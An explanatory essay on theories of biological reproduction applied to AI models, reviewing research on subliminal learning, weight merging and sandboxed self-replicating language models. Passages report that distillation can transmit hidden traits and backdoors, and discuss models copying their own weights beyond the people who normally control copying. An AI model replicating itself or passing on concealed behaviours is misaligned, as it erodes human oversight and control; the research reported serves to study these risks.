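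The philosopher Kim Sterelny and two colleagues took a position in between. They counted a resource as a replicator only if it is an adaptation for making one generation resemble the last, which might include a burrow that animals inherit and reuse. Griesemer thinks they were right to worry that not every reappearance is replication, but that they should have replaced the replicator concept instead of extending it.

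The dispute affects how we classify cultural change. Griffiths and Gray held that their theory makes it impossible to separate biological from cultural evolution. Griesemer kept the distinction by calling evolution biological when the evolving things are reproducers. Other things might still evolve if they vary and differ in fitness, but their evolution would be non-biological. On his view, then, computer files might evolve even without material overlap between parent and offspring.

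He expects the two sorts of evolution to behave differently because moving matter and sending signals have different constraints. As an example, he contrasts mailing floppy disks with communicating over the internet. The expectation is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it and acknowledges that the paper offers no empirical applications.

### Viruses, prions and jumping genes

Godfrey-Smith accepts that material overlap is important in many kinds of reproduction, but denies that a general account of evolution should require it, because some things reproduce by passing on form without matter. He calls this formal reproduction and gives three examples.

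Retroviruses such as HIV carry their genes as RNA. When one infects a cell, it inserts a DNA copy of those genes into the cell's own DNA. The cell later uses this copy to make new viral RNA and the proteins that surround it. A new virus particle closely resembles the one that started the infection but, apart from accidental recycling, contains none of its material.

Some jumping genes do something similar inside a single genome. A LINE transposon is a stretch of DNA that the cell transcribes into RNA, which encodes a few proteins. These proteins bind to the RNA, carry it into the nucleus, cut the DNA somewhere and copy the transposon's sequence in at the cut. The genome now has a second copy of the transposon, made of new material. When the cell divides, it duplicates both copies, and each new DNA molecule keeps half of the old one. The same stretch of DNA can therefore multiply with or without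 material overlap.

Prions, which cause mad cow disease, are the most extreme example. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type misfold. It passes on only its shape, and doesn't create the other proteins or determine what they consist of. Godfrey-Smith himself considers prions a very dubious case of reproduction, since a prion seems to alter something that already exists instead of producing something new.

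Retroviruses are the most important case. HIV clearly evolves, and small variations pass reliably from parent to offspring. HIV is also a serious problem for Griesemer's distinction between biological and non-biological evolution, because if a retrovirus isn't a reproducer, then by his definition HIV's evolution isn't biological, which is hard to accept.

Griesemer could point out that a retrovirus needs cells to reproduce, and that cells pass on their matter to their offspring. Godfrey-Smith grants that formal reproduction depends on things that reproduce in other ways, but he thinks this doesn't affect his point. This dependence would show that some living things must share matter with their offspring, but leave open whether every evolving thing must.

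### Godfrey-Smith's kinds of reproducer

Godfrey-Smith uses the word "reproducer" too, but he has a broader idea of what it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his three kinds:

- A simple reproducer, such as a bacterial cell, uses its own machinery, with energy and raw materials from outside.
- A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, largely through their own resources.
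- A scaffolded reproducer is something that another thing reproduces, or that gets reproduced as part of something larger. Viruses and chromosomes are examples.

Lichens show why Godfrey-Smith needs the category of collective reproducers. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria. The partners can reproduce separately, but a lichen can also shed fragments that contain both and grow into new lichens, so it is reasonable to say that the lichen reproduces too. Some small fish share a burrow with a shrimp, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it would be a stretch to say that the pair reproduces. He doesn't expect to find an exact point between these cases where collective reproduction begins.

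Godfrey-Smith's scaffolded reproducers need neither their own machinery nor material overlap with their parents. The parent only has to play the right sort of causal role, and he admits that it is hard to say what that role is and how large it must be. His account handles viruses better than Griesemer's, but it is less definite about which cases count as reproduction.

Griesemer's account also doesn't separate reproduction from growth, because both can involve material overlap. Hundreds of apparently separate aspen trees may all grow from one root system. Each trunk shares matter with the others, but that doesn't settle whether it is an offspring or a branch. Some biologists count everything that grows from one fertilized egg as a single individual. The ecologist Daniel Janzen applied this even to dandelions, many of which make seeds without sex. He regarded all the dandelions descended without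 sex from one plant as a single large, scattered organism.

The answer matters because fitness depends on the number of offspring. If a thousand dandelions are one individual, they count as one parent's growth rather than its reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith objects that, by the same reasoning, bacteria that divide without mutating would only be growing, although bacteria plainly reproduce and evolve. He adds that "genetically identical" is never quite accurate. Using a typical mutation rate, he estimates that a human cell picks up about 1.8 single-letter DNA changes per division, so even the cells of one body differ slightly.

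### Did Griesemer's reply weaken his claim?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer replied in 2014 that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the overlap requirement, and that his own main concern was that parents cause their offspring.

If that is all Griesemer meant, the tree loses its first fork. An original page is one of the causes of its photocopy, so causation can't separate copying from reproduction. His earlier paper is also hard to read so loosely. He wrote there that transferring a pattern without transferring matter, as happens when a crystal grows, is not sufficient for reproduction, so Godfrey-Smith seems to have read him correctly.

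Griesemer had another reply that kept the overlap requirement. In a conference abstract, *Scaffolded Development* (2013), he argued that HIV is a reproducer whose development depends on scaffolding. Scaffolding here means any interaction that helps a developing thing gain a capacity it would otherwise gain more slowly, with more difficulty, with lower probability, or not at all. Godfrey-Smith's term "scaffolded reproducer" refers instead to how something gets reproduced, though a virus inside a cell could be an example of both. Griesemer said that the material relations between parent and offspring in HIV are far more complicated than a simple contrast between form and matter allows.

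Griesemer developed the idea in a 2014 book chapter about hybrids. When HIV enters a cell, an enzyme builds a strand of DNA along the virus's RNA. For a time the two are joined in one hybrid molecule, and then the RNA breaks down and the DNA remains. According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science review *Developing Scaffolds in Evolution, Culture, and Cognition*, Griesemer holds that these hybrids pass developmental capacities to later stages of the virus through "the material overlap of parts".

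He is right that the hybrid shares material with the RNA before it and the DNA after it. But overlap between neighboring stages doesn't guarantee overlap between the first stage and the last. Suppose a locksmith presses a key into wax, removes it and pours metal into the mold. The wax is briefly joined to the old key and later to the new metal, but the new key contains nothing from the old one. A new virus particle likewise contains nothing from the old particle, so it fails Griesemer's 2000 test, which requires that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent.

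Griesemer could answer that a key doesn't develop and a virus does. That is a real difference, but then development, not shared matter, separates the virus from the key. So either reply weakens the original claim. The first gives up the overlap requirement, and the second keeps it but no longer requires any of the parent's matter to reach the offspring. His ideas about development don't depend on the requirement, so they survive the objection. He also revised them in *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles* (2016), where he acknowledged that his account had assumed simple life cycles, although most organisms have more complex ones, and used scaffolded hybrids to extend it.

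In *Thermodynamics, and the origin of replicators*, Wilkins proposed a compromise. He agreed with Godfrey-Smith about overlap and suggested that a reproducer must pass on physical structure through direct physical interaction, but need not pass on any parts. One layer of a crystal could do this by acting as a template for the next. This keeps Griesemer's insistence on physical causes, but it includes crystals, which Griesemer had deliberately excluded.

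### The reconstitutor

In 2022, Sophie Veigl, Javier Suárez and Adrian Stencel went further and proposed replacing the reproducer with the reconstitutor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reconstitutor as a structure that reappears in every generation, regardless of what causes its reconstruction. The earlier structure doesn't have to supply matter to the later one, or even help to produce it.

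In the encyclopedia, Wilkins and Bourrat argue that this is too permissive, because it would be difficult to predict how a population will evolve without knowing what passes between generations. For example, in Bourrat's imaginary population, height depends only on where each individual lives along a food gradient. Tallness reappears in each generation, so it would seem to qualify as a reconstitutor. But it would disappear from a family as soon as the food moved, and a biologist who knew only that tallness kept reappearing couldn't have predicted that.

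Wilkins and Bourrat also argue that the reconstitutor erases the distinction between two ways a population can change. Its members may themselves change, which Lewontin called transformational evolution, or some variants may leave more offspring than others, which he called variational evolution. The encyclopedia gives mutation and selection as examples. This distinction is central to population genetics and to the Price equation, which separates selection from transmission. Wilkins and Bourrat would want extremely strong arguments, or clear practical advantages, before giving it up.

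Bourrat has a stake in this second criticism, because his defense of perfect inheritance also depends on keeping selection and mutation apart. The argument about prediction doesn't rely on that defense. Wilkins and Bourrat also find material overlap too restrictive, and would instead require a causal connection between parent and offspring, which retroviruses would have.

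## Which ways of making a new AI model count as reproduction?

Developers can make a new model by copying a weight file, fine-tuning a checkpoint, distilling one model into another, or merging the weights of two models. They can also start from random weights and follow a training recipe that worked before. Griesemer and Godfrey-Smith wrote about organisms and viruses, so we have to infer from their accounts whether each of these five processes counts as reproduction.

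Godfrey-Smith starts from an informal idea of reproduction in which a new individual appears, a particular earlier individual is mainly responsible for it, and the two are of broadly the same kind. This excludes growth, things that arise without definite parents, and waste or artifacts. He adds that the idea could apply to non-biological things.

The exclusion of artifacts doesn't automatically rule out AI models, even though people make them. A dam isn't a beaver's offspring, because dams and beavers are different kinds of thing. For the same reason, a model isn't the offspring of the company that built it, but it could still be the offspring of another model.

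### Copying a weight file

A program copies a weight file by reading its numbers and writing them to another disk. All the numbers are transferred, normally without error, but no physical material is, because the second disk stores them in its own material. Griesemer would therefore classify this as copying rather than reproduction, and put the copied file on the same side branch of his tree as a photocopy.

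It is harder to say whether a copied file develops. A computer can copy the new file again as soon as it exists, which resembles Griesemer's null development. But the chemical cycles he had in mind regenerate themselves, while a weight file contains no machinery for copying anything. A computer can copy a file of random numbers just as easily, but somebody has a reason to copy the trained model.

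The original file counts as a parent on Griesemer's looser reading, which requires only that parents cause their offspring, because the copy's numbers would have been different if the original's had been. The file also fits Godfrey-Smith's category of scaffolded reproducers, things that something else reproduces, as a cell reproduces a virus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith also applies this category to social and cultural evolution, so the file can qualify even though people and programs do the copying.

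It is also unclear how to count the copies. A thousand downloads of one checkpoint could be a thousand offspring or, like Janzen's dandelions, one large scattered individual that has grown. Copied files can be identical, while cells never quite are. But if bacteria that divide without mutating still reproduce, as Godfrey-Smith holds, then identical copies can still count as offspring rather than growth.

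### Fine-tuning a checkpoint

In full fine-tuning, a training program can change every weight in the model. Developers often use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a grid of the original weights, and W is the grid that the fine-tuned model uses. B and A are two much thinner grids whose product is the same size as W₀. The rank, r, is the length of their shorter sides, and α controls the strength of the change. For example, if W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many.

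How faithfully fine-tuning passes on the weights depends on which version of the new model is compared with the parent. The stored version consists of the parent's unchanged weights and a small extra file. But after the computer adds the two together, almost every number in the grid of weights may differ from the parent's.

Adapters also come closer than anything else here to material overlap. A server can keep one copy of the original weights in memory and run several adapters on it, so several fine-tuned models share the same physical memory. This is more like aspen trunks sharing a root system than a bacterium dividing, because no model passes the shared part on to another. Griesemer's strict criterion requires parts of the parent to become parts of the offspring, along with working mechanisms of development, and the adapter receives neither.

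Fine-tuning involves something like development. *Task Ecologies* treats the changes within a training run that way, and a fine-tuned model may gain abilities that make people want to copy it. Whether fine-tuning also involves reproduction depends partly on whether the developer keeps the original model. Saving the result as a separate checkpoint creates a second model, but overwriting the original changes the existing one, which looks more like growth.

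A model made by training an old checkpoint on new data differs from that checkpoint mostly because of the data and resembles it mostly because of the old weights. Since heredity is about resemblance, the old checkpoint can reasonably be called the parent, and the new model can be a scaffolded reproducer even though its weights differ from the parent's.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a distilled student can acquire traits that nobody could find in the teacher's outputs, even though the student receives none of the teacher's weights. They called this subliminal learning.

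Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told an existing model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answers that contained anything besides correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. Then they asked the student to name its favorite animal. For comparison, they trained a control student on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved anything.

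In many cases, the students named the teacher's favorite animal more often than the control did, as Cloud's team had found. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tried politicians and got a larger effect. In the Qwen model, a student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. A simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

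The effect is uneven. Qwen students became less likely than the control to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. A third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect. In experiments with 30 color preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often also picked up traits related to the teacher's. So distillation can pass on more than developers intend, but much less accurately than copying a file does. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students also acquired capabilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off.

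Cloud's team found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and they gave a mathematical reason for this. The teacher is the base model with a small change, and the student starts as the base model without it. Under suitable conditions, training the student to match the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights partly in the direction of that change.

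Later papers explain this in terms of what happens inside the models. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns to shift its internal activity in much the same direction as the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that both models must connect preferences to number choices in the same way, and so must start from the same weights.

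That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) experimented mainly with Pythia, a family of small models that researchers have retrained under slightly different conditions. They counted how many students became more likely to name the chosen animal than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97 percent did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two base models started from the same random weights but saw their training data in a different order, 47 percent did, with a median gain of 6 points. When both the starting weights and the order differed, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, although one student gained 61 points.

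A common base helps greatly when the student learns from numbers, but it is not required. It matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next fragment of text. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base did. However, the probabilities include those for animal names, so the preference may not be very hidden. When the researchers removed the animal names in one experiment, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, while some of the preference still passed between models with the same base.

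Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that an acquired trait may appear only in certain contexts. One Qwen student, trained with the model's standard opening instruction, named wolves in 50 percent of its answers with that instruction and 13 percent with none, compared with about 9 percent before training. Measured inheritance from teacher to student would therefore depend on how the student was deployed.

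These results weaken the idea that AI heredity consists of copying weights, because a trait can pass from one model to another without any weights being copied between them. Still, when the training data is only numbers, traits pass best between models that started as copies of the same base model.

Distillation is difficult to classify as reproduction. The teacher is one of the causes of the trained student, which is enough for reproduction on Griesemer's looser reading. But in these experiments the student already existed, and the teacher's outputs only altered it. Godfrey-Smith had a similar doubt about whether prions reproduce. A student that starts from random weights and learns nearly everything from one teacher more plausibly counts as its offspring.

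### Merging two models

Developers can merge two models by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the base model, 0.34 in one fine-tuned version and 0.28 in another. The merged weight is 0.31, which keeps half of each version's change. This tends to work best when both versions come from the same base. Two models that developed separately may use the same position in the file for unrelated purposes, so averaging the two numbers may be useless.

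A model made by averaging the weights of two others has two parents but is a copy of neither, so it is an example of heredity without replication. In species with two parents, biologists measure heritability as the slope of offspring traits against the average of their parents' traits. Each weight in the merged model is exactly the average of the parents' corresponding weights, so the slope is 1 for every weight, even though the model may not match either parent on any of them.

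Averaging models' weights reduces variation. If pairs of models with unrelated values for some weight merge at random, the variance of that weight halves in each generation, so about 3 percent is left after five. Nineteenth-century critics of Darwin raised the same problem when people thought that inheritance blended the parents' traits. Genes mostly don't have this problem because parents pass them on whole, so a rare variant can have no visible effect in one generation and its full effect in a later one. The loss may matter less for models in practice, because further fine-tuning can restore variation and averaging the weights doesn't necessarily average the behavior.

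Other methods take some layers or some changes from one parent and the rest from the other, which is closer to how chromosomes exchange segments. These methods also give some support to the view that patterns within the file are the replicators, since a pattern can be copied out of the file it arose in. But a pattern that depends on many layers may not survive the merge.

On Godfrey-Smith's account, merging models can be scaffolded reproduction with two parents. The parents' weights cause the result, and a merging program combines them. No material passes from the parents to the merged model, which needs no development unless the developer trains it further.

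### Training again from the same recipe

A developer can also keep the architecture, training program and data, and start again from random weights. The new model will resemble the earlier one in many ways, and may speak the same languages and make similar mistakes, but none of its weights come from the earlier model. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the internal likeness is limited, since Pythia models with nearly the same recipe passed on far less through numbers than models with the same base did.

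Of the ways to make a new model, a full training run involves the most development, because it turns random numbers into a working model, but it has the weakest claim to a parent. A file copy has an obvious parent and hardly develops at all. Griesemer's reproducers have both a parent and development, because the parent supplies the parts that make development possible. In AI, the training program and the data center supply those parts instead.

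Sometimes the old model plays a part in making the new one. Developers may reuse a recipe because the old model sold well, or the new training data may contain text that the old model wrote. On the looser reading, that could make the old model a parent, but then a rival's model that inspired the developers could be a parent too. It seems better to say that the recipe is what gets passed on. People copy code and lists of data, which may themselves be scaffolded reproducers, and use the recipe to build each new model.

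| | File copy | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Merging | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | All the weights | Altered weights, or the originals with an adapter | Behavior, through outputs | A blend or mixture of weights | The recipe, but no weights |
| How faithfully | Normally exactly | Often closely, depending on the training | Very unevenly | Partly from each parent | General resemblance |
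| Does matter pass? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Development | None needed | Further training | Training of the student | None needed | A full training run |
| Main causes | Original file and copying program | Old checkpoint, new data and training program | Teacher's outputs, student's starting weights and training program | Both parents' files and merging program | Recipe, data and developers |
| Griesemer's strict criterion | No | No | No | No | No |
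| Griesemer's looser reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Scaffolded reproduction | Yes | Yes, if saved separately | Doubtful | Yes, with two parents | Not of the model |
| Reconstitutor | Yes | Yes, for traits that reappear | Yes, for traits that reappear | Yes, for traits that reappear | Yes |

The strict criterion excludes all five processes, while the reconstitutor concept includes them all because it requires only that a structure reappear in each generation, so neither helps much in telling them apart. Godfrey-Smith's account is more useful because it separates a checkpoint with a definite parent from one that merely came from the same production process. It leaves distillation as a borderline case.

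### Could the reproducing unit be larger than the model?

A model cannot produce a new model without people and computers, so perhaps the thing that reproduces includes them. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers whether humans and AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual. Such mergers have precedents. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

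Rainey is interested in cases where the new partner comes from inside the lineage it later joins, as AI comes from human activity. He cites experiments with microbes in which mutant cells that exploited simple groups of cells came to help those groups reproduce, somewhat as eggs and sperm do for animals. But a lineage that arises from within can also remain harmful to its host. Tasmanian devils, for example, suffer from a contagious cancer whose cells descend from one animal's body and mutate as they spread to others.

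It is not enough, in his view, for humans and AI to depend on each other. The combination itself must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, and some combinations must leave more descendants than others. He describes three ways in which AI might come to be involved:

- AI systems persist and change how humans evolve, but do not reproduce.
- AI systems form evolving lineages of their own, which then become partners of humans.
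- Children receive AI systems derived from those that their parents used, so that the human and the AI pass on together.

Rainey places today's large language models in the first group. He says they have "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them and keep the improvements. On this view, successive versions of a model are one long-lasting system that changes, more like a person who learns than a family with children.

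This description suits a product that one company keeps updating. It fits less well when many developers download a checkpoint and fine-tune it separately, since the original and its altered versions then exist side by side. Rainey stresses that current systems don't reproduce independently, but neither do scaffolded reproducers such as viruses. He also accepts that social institutions can support the reproduction of a human and AI together, so it isn't obvious why similar support shouldn't count for the AI alone.

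He considers the third route the clearest candidate for a new individual. The child would need only a reliable rule that gives it a system reflecting its parents' use, not any AI in its body or genes. But the rule might be hard to maintain, because human generations last decades and companies replace models within months or years. By the time the child became a parent, its AI might retain very little of the one it had received. If a company updated everyone's system at once, all the combinations would change together, with no selection among them.

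Businesses might reproduce faster. Rainey suggests that a company could encode its routines, knowledge and decisions in an AI system, which others could copy into a new setting. The copy would recruit new staff and build a descendant company resembling the first. Competition could favor the companies whose descendants resembled them most reliably, and employees would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the AI's routines. He warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though humans had started the partnership.

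This is speculation, as Rainey acknowledges, and a franchise with a detailed manual already does some of it without AI. But the larger unit can meet the condition of material overlap, which weight files cannot. When employees leave one company to found another, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic, parts of the old company become parts of the new one. A program for a workshop at the KLI, an Austrian research institute, also applies material overlap to "genes, bodies or institutions". The employees may also bring skills that help the new company develop. Someone would have to study companies to find out whether the second company inherits enough of the first one's traits for selection to work on them.

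### Does a poor fit count against the concept?

A defender of AI evolution could reply that Griesemer designed the concept of a reproducer for living things. In *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles*, he describes biological reproduction as a material process. Weight files don't fit that description, but this only shows that copying them isn't biological reproduction, and nobody claimed it was. Griesemer also allows that things other than reproducers may evolve.

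The reply succeeds against anyone who argues that AI can't evolve because files share no matter. The strict criterion already has trouble with HIV, which certainly evolves, so it would be odd to use it to rule out evolution in software.

Material overlap may still be relevant to AI models. Griesemer valued it because it makes offspring less dependent on their surroundings, and weight files lack this advantage. They need computers, electricity and someone or something to start the copying, and would stop multiplying without these. A virus depends on its host in a similar way and can still do great harm, so dependence doesn't guarantee safety. But it does mean that people can control a scaffolded reproducer by controlling whatever reproduces it.

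## Do language models that copy their own weights evolve?

If a model could copy itself, controlling the people and machines that reproduce it would give less protection. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden tested whether language models that copy themselves can also evolve. This appears to be the most direct test so far.

He ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no network access. The sandbox ran their programs under the same rules for every model, much as a cell supplies machinery to any virus that enters it. Hintze compares several ways of reproducing, including these four:

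| Method | What offspring inherit | Where changes come from | Size of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy | The exact weights | Nowhere | Not tested; he cites earlier work |
| Retraining | A text | Errors in writing out the text | Up to 1.2 million parameters |
| Mutated weights | Altered weights | Random changes to the weights | About 11,000 parameters |
| Teaching | A text and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | 600 million parameters |

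### Exact copies

Hintze argues that a model that copies its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because all the copies are identical. This is true of a single lineage if nothing else changes the file, but a population that already contains different files can still evolve.

Suppose a website hosts 100 copies of a model that scores 60 on some test and 100 copies of a model that scores 80. Users make one new copy from each copy of the weaker model and three from each copy of the stronger one, then delete the old copies. The average score rises from 70 to 75, although every copy is exact. In the Price equation, the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for all five points. If the difference in scores caused the difference in copying, this is evolution by natural selection by Godfrey-Smith's definition.

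However, the average can never go above 80, and once the weaker model is gone, there is no variation left to select. Exact copying can make an existing variant more common but can't create a new one. Developers create new variants whenever they fine-tune, merge or retrain models, so exact copying doesn't prevent AI models in general from evolving.

### Inheriting a text

To get variation, Hintze had the offspring inherit a text instead of weights. The text contained the instructions for making a new model, which also learned to write the text out again. Any mistakes in the copy were mutations. Training was the new model's development, and its weights started from scratch in every generation.

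The first ancestor had about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 texts a model wrote were exact copies. The rest had fatal errors, because almost any change to the instructions stopped them from working. Hintze then added text that had no function. A typo in that text passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, and to all 20 offspring of one of those, which showed that mutations could be inherited.

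To test selection, he needed a model with more room to improve. He started a population of 100 from an ancestor with about 27,000 parameters, which made exact copies of its text only about 5.5 percent of the time. Every model had the same amount of computation, so those that needed less for training could leave more offspring. The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of three early generations. But after 16 generations, the average working model made exact copies 92 percent of the time. All 88 working models in the last generation carried the same two mutations, which accounted for the improvement.

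In an earlier population, Hintze chose the parents by how few resources they used to reproduce. One mutant used extremely few because it barely trained its model, and it won 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population was extinct a generation later.

Selection could also improve performance on a task. In one lineage, the text included a table of moves for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. After 107 rounds of selection on game scores, the table produced perfect play. Text decayed when selection did not act on it. Another lineage carried 100 facts, and the model could at first answer a question about each. After 300 rounds, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

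Shvartzman and Ram (2024) set a precedent for this approach in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*. They evolved 1,000 small networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognize handwritten digits and to copy a string of 100 bits that described its design. The offspring inherited the string but not the weights. The population adapted, and its mutation rate also evolved.

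In both experiments, selection improved the populations even though parents passed no weights to their offspring. This counts against the view that weights must be what evolves in AI. The text or string is the better candidate for a replicator here, while the weights are more like a body that each generation has to grow again.

### Inheriting mutated weights

Hintze also tried the reverse, in which offspring inherited their parents' weights, with small random changes, but not the text those weights produced. That text contained the program for copying the weights and the table of moves for the block game. Models with better game scores had more offspring, and models whose copying program failed had none.

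He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled 50 percent of the blocks correctly. Working models improved, but only to between 57 and 60 percent on average. The best possible table that doesn't use memory scores 77.5 percent.

At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them. In twelve others, a mutation disabled the step that altered the weights, so the models made exact copies of themselves. These models spread because none of their offspring were broken mutants, but they could no longer adapt. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent, but all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

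The main problem was that the same blind mutation process altered every part of the text. About 70 percent of the text was program code, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the copying program instead of changing how the model played. Lower mutation rates protected the program but produced fewer new ways of playing for selection to act on. The lineage that learned to play perfectly had avoided this problem because its mutations fell mostly in the table of moves.

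The poor result therefore seems to come from this arrangement, not from a general difficulty with inheriting weights. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, had much more success with small networks that weren't language models. In their design, each offspring begins as an exact copy of its parent's weights, and a separate part of the parent network generates changes to add to them. The offspring inherit this part too, so selection can adjust how much they vary. The design always adds a little noise as well, which prevents mutation from stopping altogether.

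In one test, the networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers swapped the left and right controls at generation 600 and swapped them back at generation 1,000. The best networks recovered a perfect score after both swaps in all ten runs, while none of the other evolutionary methods did so consistently. Variation in the population rose soon after each swap and later fell. So weights can be inherited, mutated and improved by selection if mutations leave the copying process intact. It is less clear whether this design would work for language models, because the part that generates the changes grows quickly with the size of the network it alters.

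### Teaching a child model

For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 600 million parameters. Its child started from random weights and learned to match the parent's predictions on text the parent had written, which is a form of distillation. The child also learned to write out the inherited text.

After about 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) of training, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. For example, if guessing scores 25 percent and the parent scores 61, a child that recovers a third of the margin scores 37. The child learned to copy the inherited text before it learned most of its parent's knowledge. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the copies it wrote worked. It also kept more of the facts its parent predicted with the most confidence.

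Making this child took about two days on a rented data-center processor. Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 children more thoroughly, on 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. He measured only one generation of teaching, so we don't know how much knowledge a grandchild would lose or whether selection could make up for the loss. The smallest model that wrote a working self-replicator had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model he had the resources to teach.

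The evidence from all these experiments is preliminary. The paper is a single-author submission to the journal *Artificial Life*, and Hintze plans to release the code only on acceptance. The populations that evolved consisted of tiny models, and a network with billions of weights might tolerate mutations much better than one with 11,000.

The experiments also leave out copying by people. When a developer copies a checkpoint, they use an ordinary program that a fault in the model can't break. Mutational collapse of the kind Hintze saw is therefore a problem for models that have to copy themselves, but we can learn little from it about models that people copy.

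### Merging, mutating and selecting larger models

In two other experiments, outside programs copy and combine the models, which is closer to how developers work. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) started with ten versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a different subject. In each of ten rounds, a program averaged the adapters of selected pairs, made small random changes to some of them, and favored those that scored best on 200 sample questions.

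Across 12 datasets, the final models beat the best starting model by 4.5 to 37 percent in relative terms. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose from 40.8 to 49.3 percent. Random changes to the weights did not cause a collapse here. This fits Hintze's explanation, since the adapters didn't contain the copying program, but the changes were also very small.

A single merge, without repeated selection, produced most of the gain on a set of science questions. The best starting model scored 57.3 percent, one merge of all ten models scored 69.0, and ten rounds of evolution reached 70.7. On GSM8K, a single merge did slightly worse than the best starting model, so the later rounds mattered more.

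Zhang and colleagues tested the role of selection in an extended version of their method, which also adjusted each model toward the best ones and pooled the answers of the top three. When they chose survivors at random, scores on three datasets fell by an average of 14.7 percent. Removing mutation lowered them by only 4.7 percent. Selection clearly contributed to the scores, but ten rounds on a fixed set of tests can't show whether such a population would keep improving.

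Developers most often alter an inherited model by fine-tuning it, but neither this method nor Hintze's experiments included fine-tuning between generations. Hintze discusses, but did not test, a version in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on data that it also inherits and varies. He suggests calling this "Lamarckian self-modification" instead of Darwinian evolution. Lamarckism is the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. The process could still be natural selection on Godfrey-Smith's account, which doesn't require variation to be random.

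In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) tested something similar, but with outside training data. He followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. Each child started with its parent's adapter, learned one new skill from 300 examples, and practiced older skills on 150 more. In the lineages that never merged, accuracy across all six skills rose from about 60 percent to 80 percent. These lineages also kept their first skill, so altered weights can pass on improvements that build on each other.

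Merging with another current lineage in every generation reduced accuracy from 65 to 27 percent. Lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66 percent, and those that merged only when the result beat the unmerged parent reached 79 percent.

Gilestro also added selection by replacing the worst lineage in each generation with a copy of the best. This raised average accuracy early on but hardly changed the final level. Lineages that never merged reached 80.4 percent with selection and 79.6 percent without it. He explains that every lineage eventually learned every skill, so selection only helped the population reach the limit of one adapter sooner. A single model trained on the whole course also reached 80 percent. Inheritance and training therefore explain the improvement here, and selection adds little.

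In these experiments, which models survived depended on fixed tests, computing budgets or the ability to reproduce, not on human choices. Customers also care about price, convenience and trust, and their preferences change, so market selection could favor different traits.

Gilestro argues that the unit of inheritance in model populations is more a convention, or way of answering a class of questions, than a set of weights. For instance, one model might answer a question with two possible answers with "yes" or "no", and another with "1" or "2".

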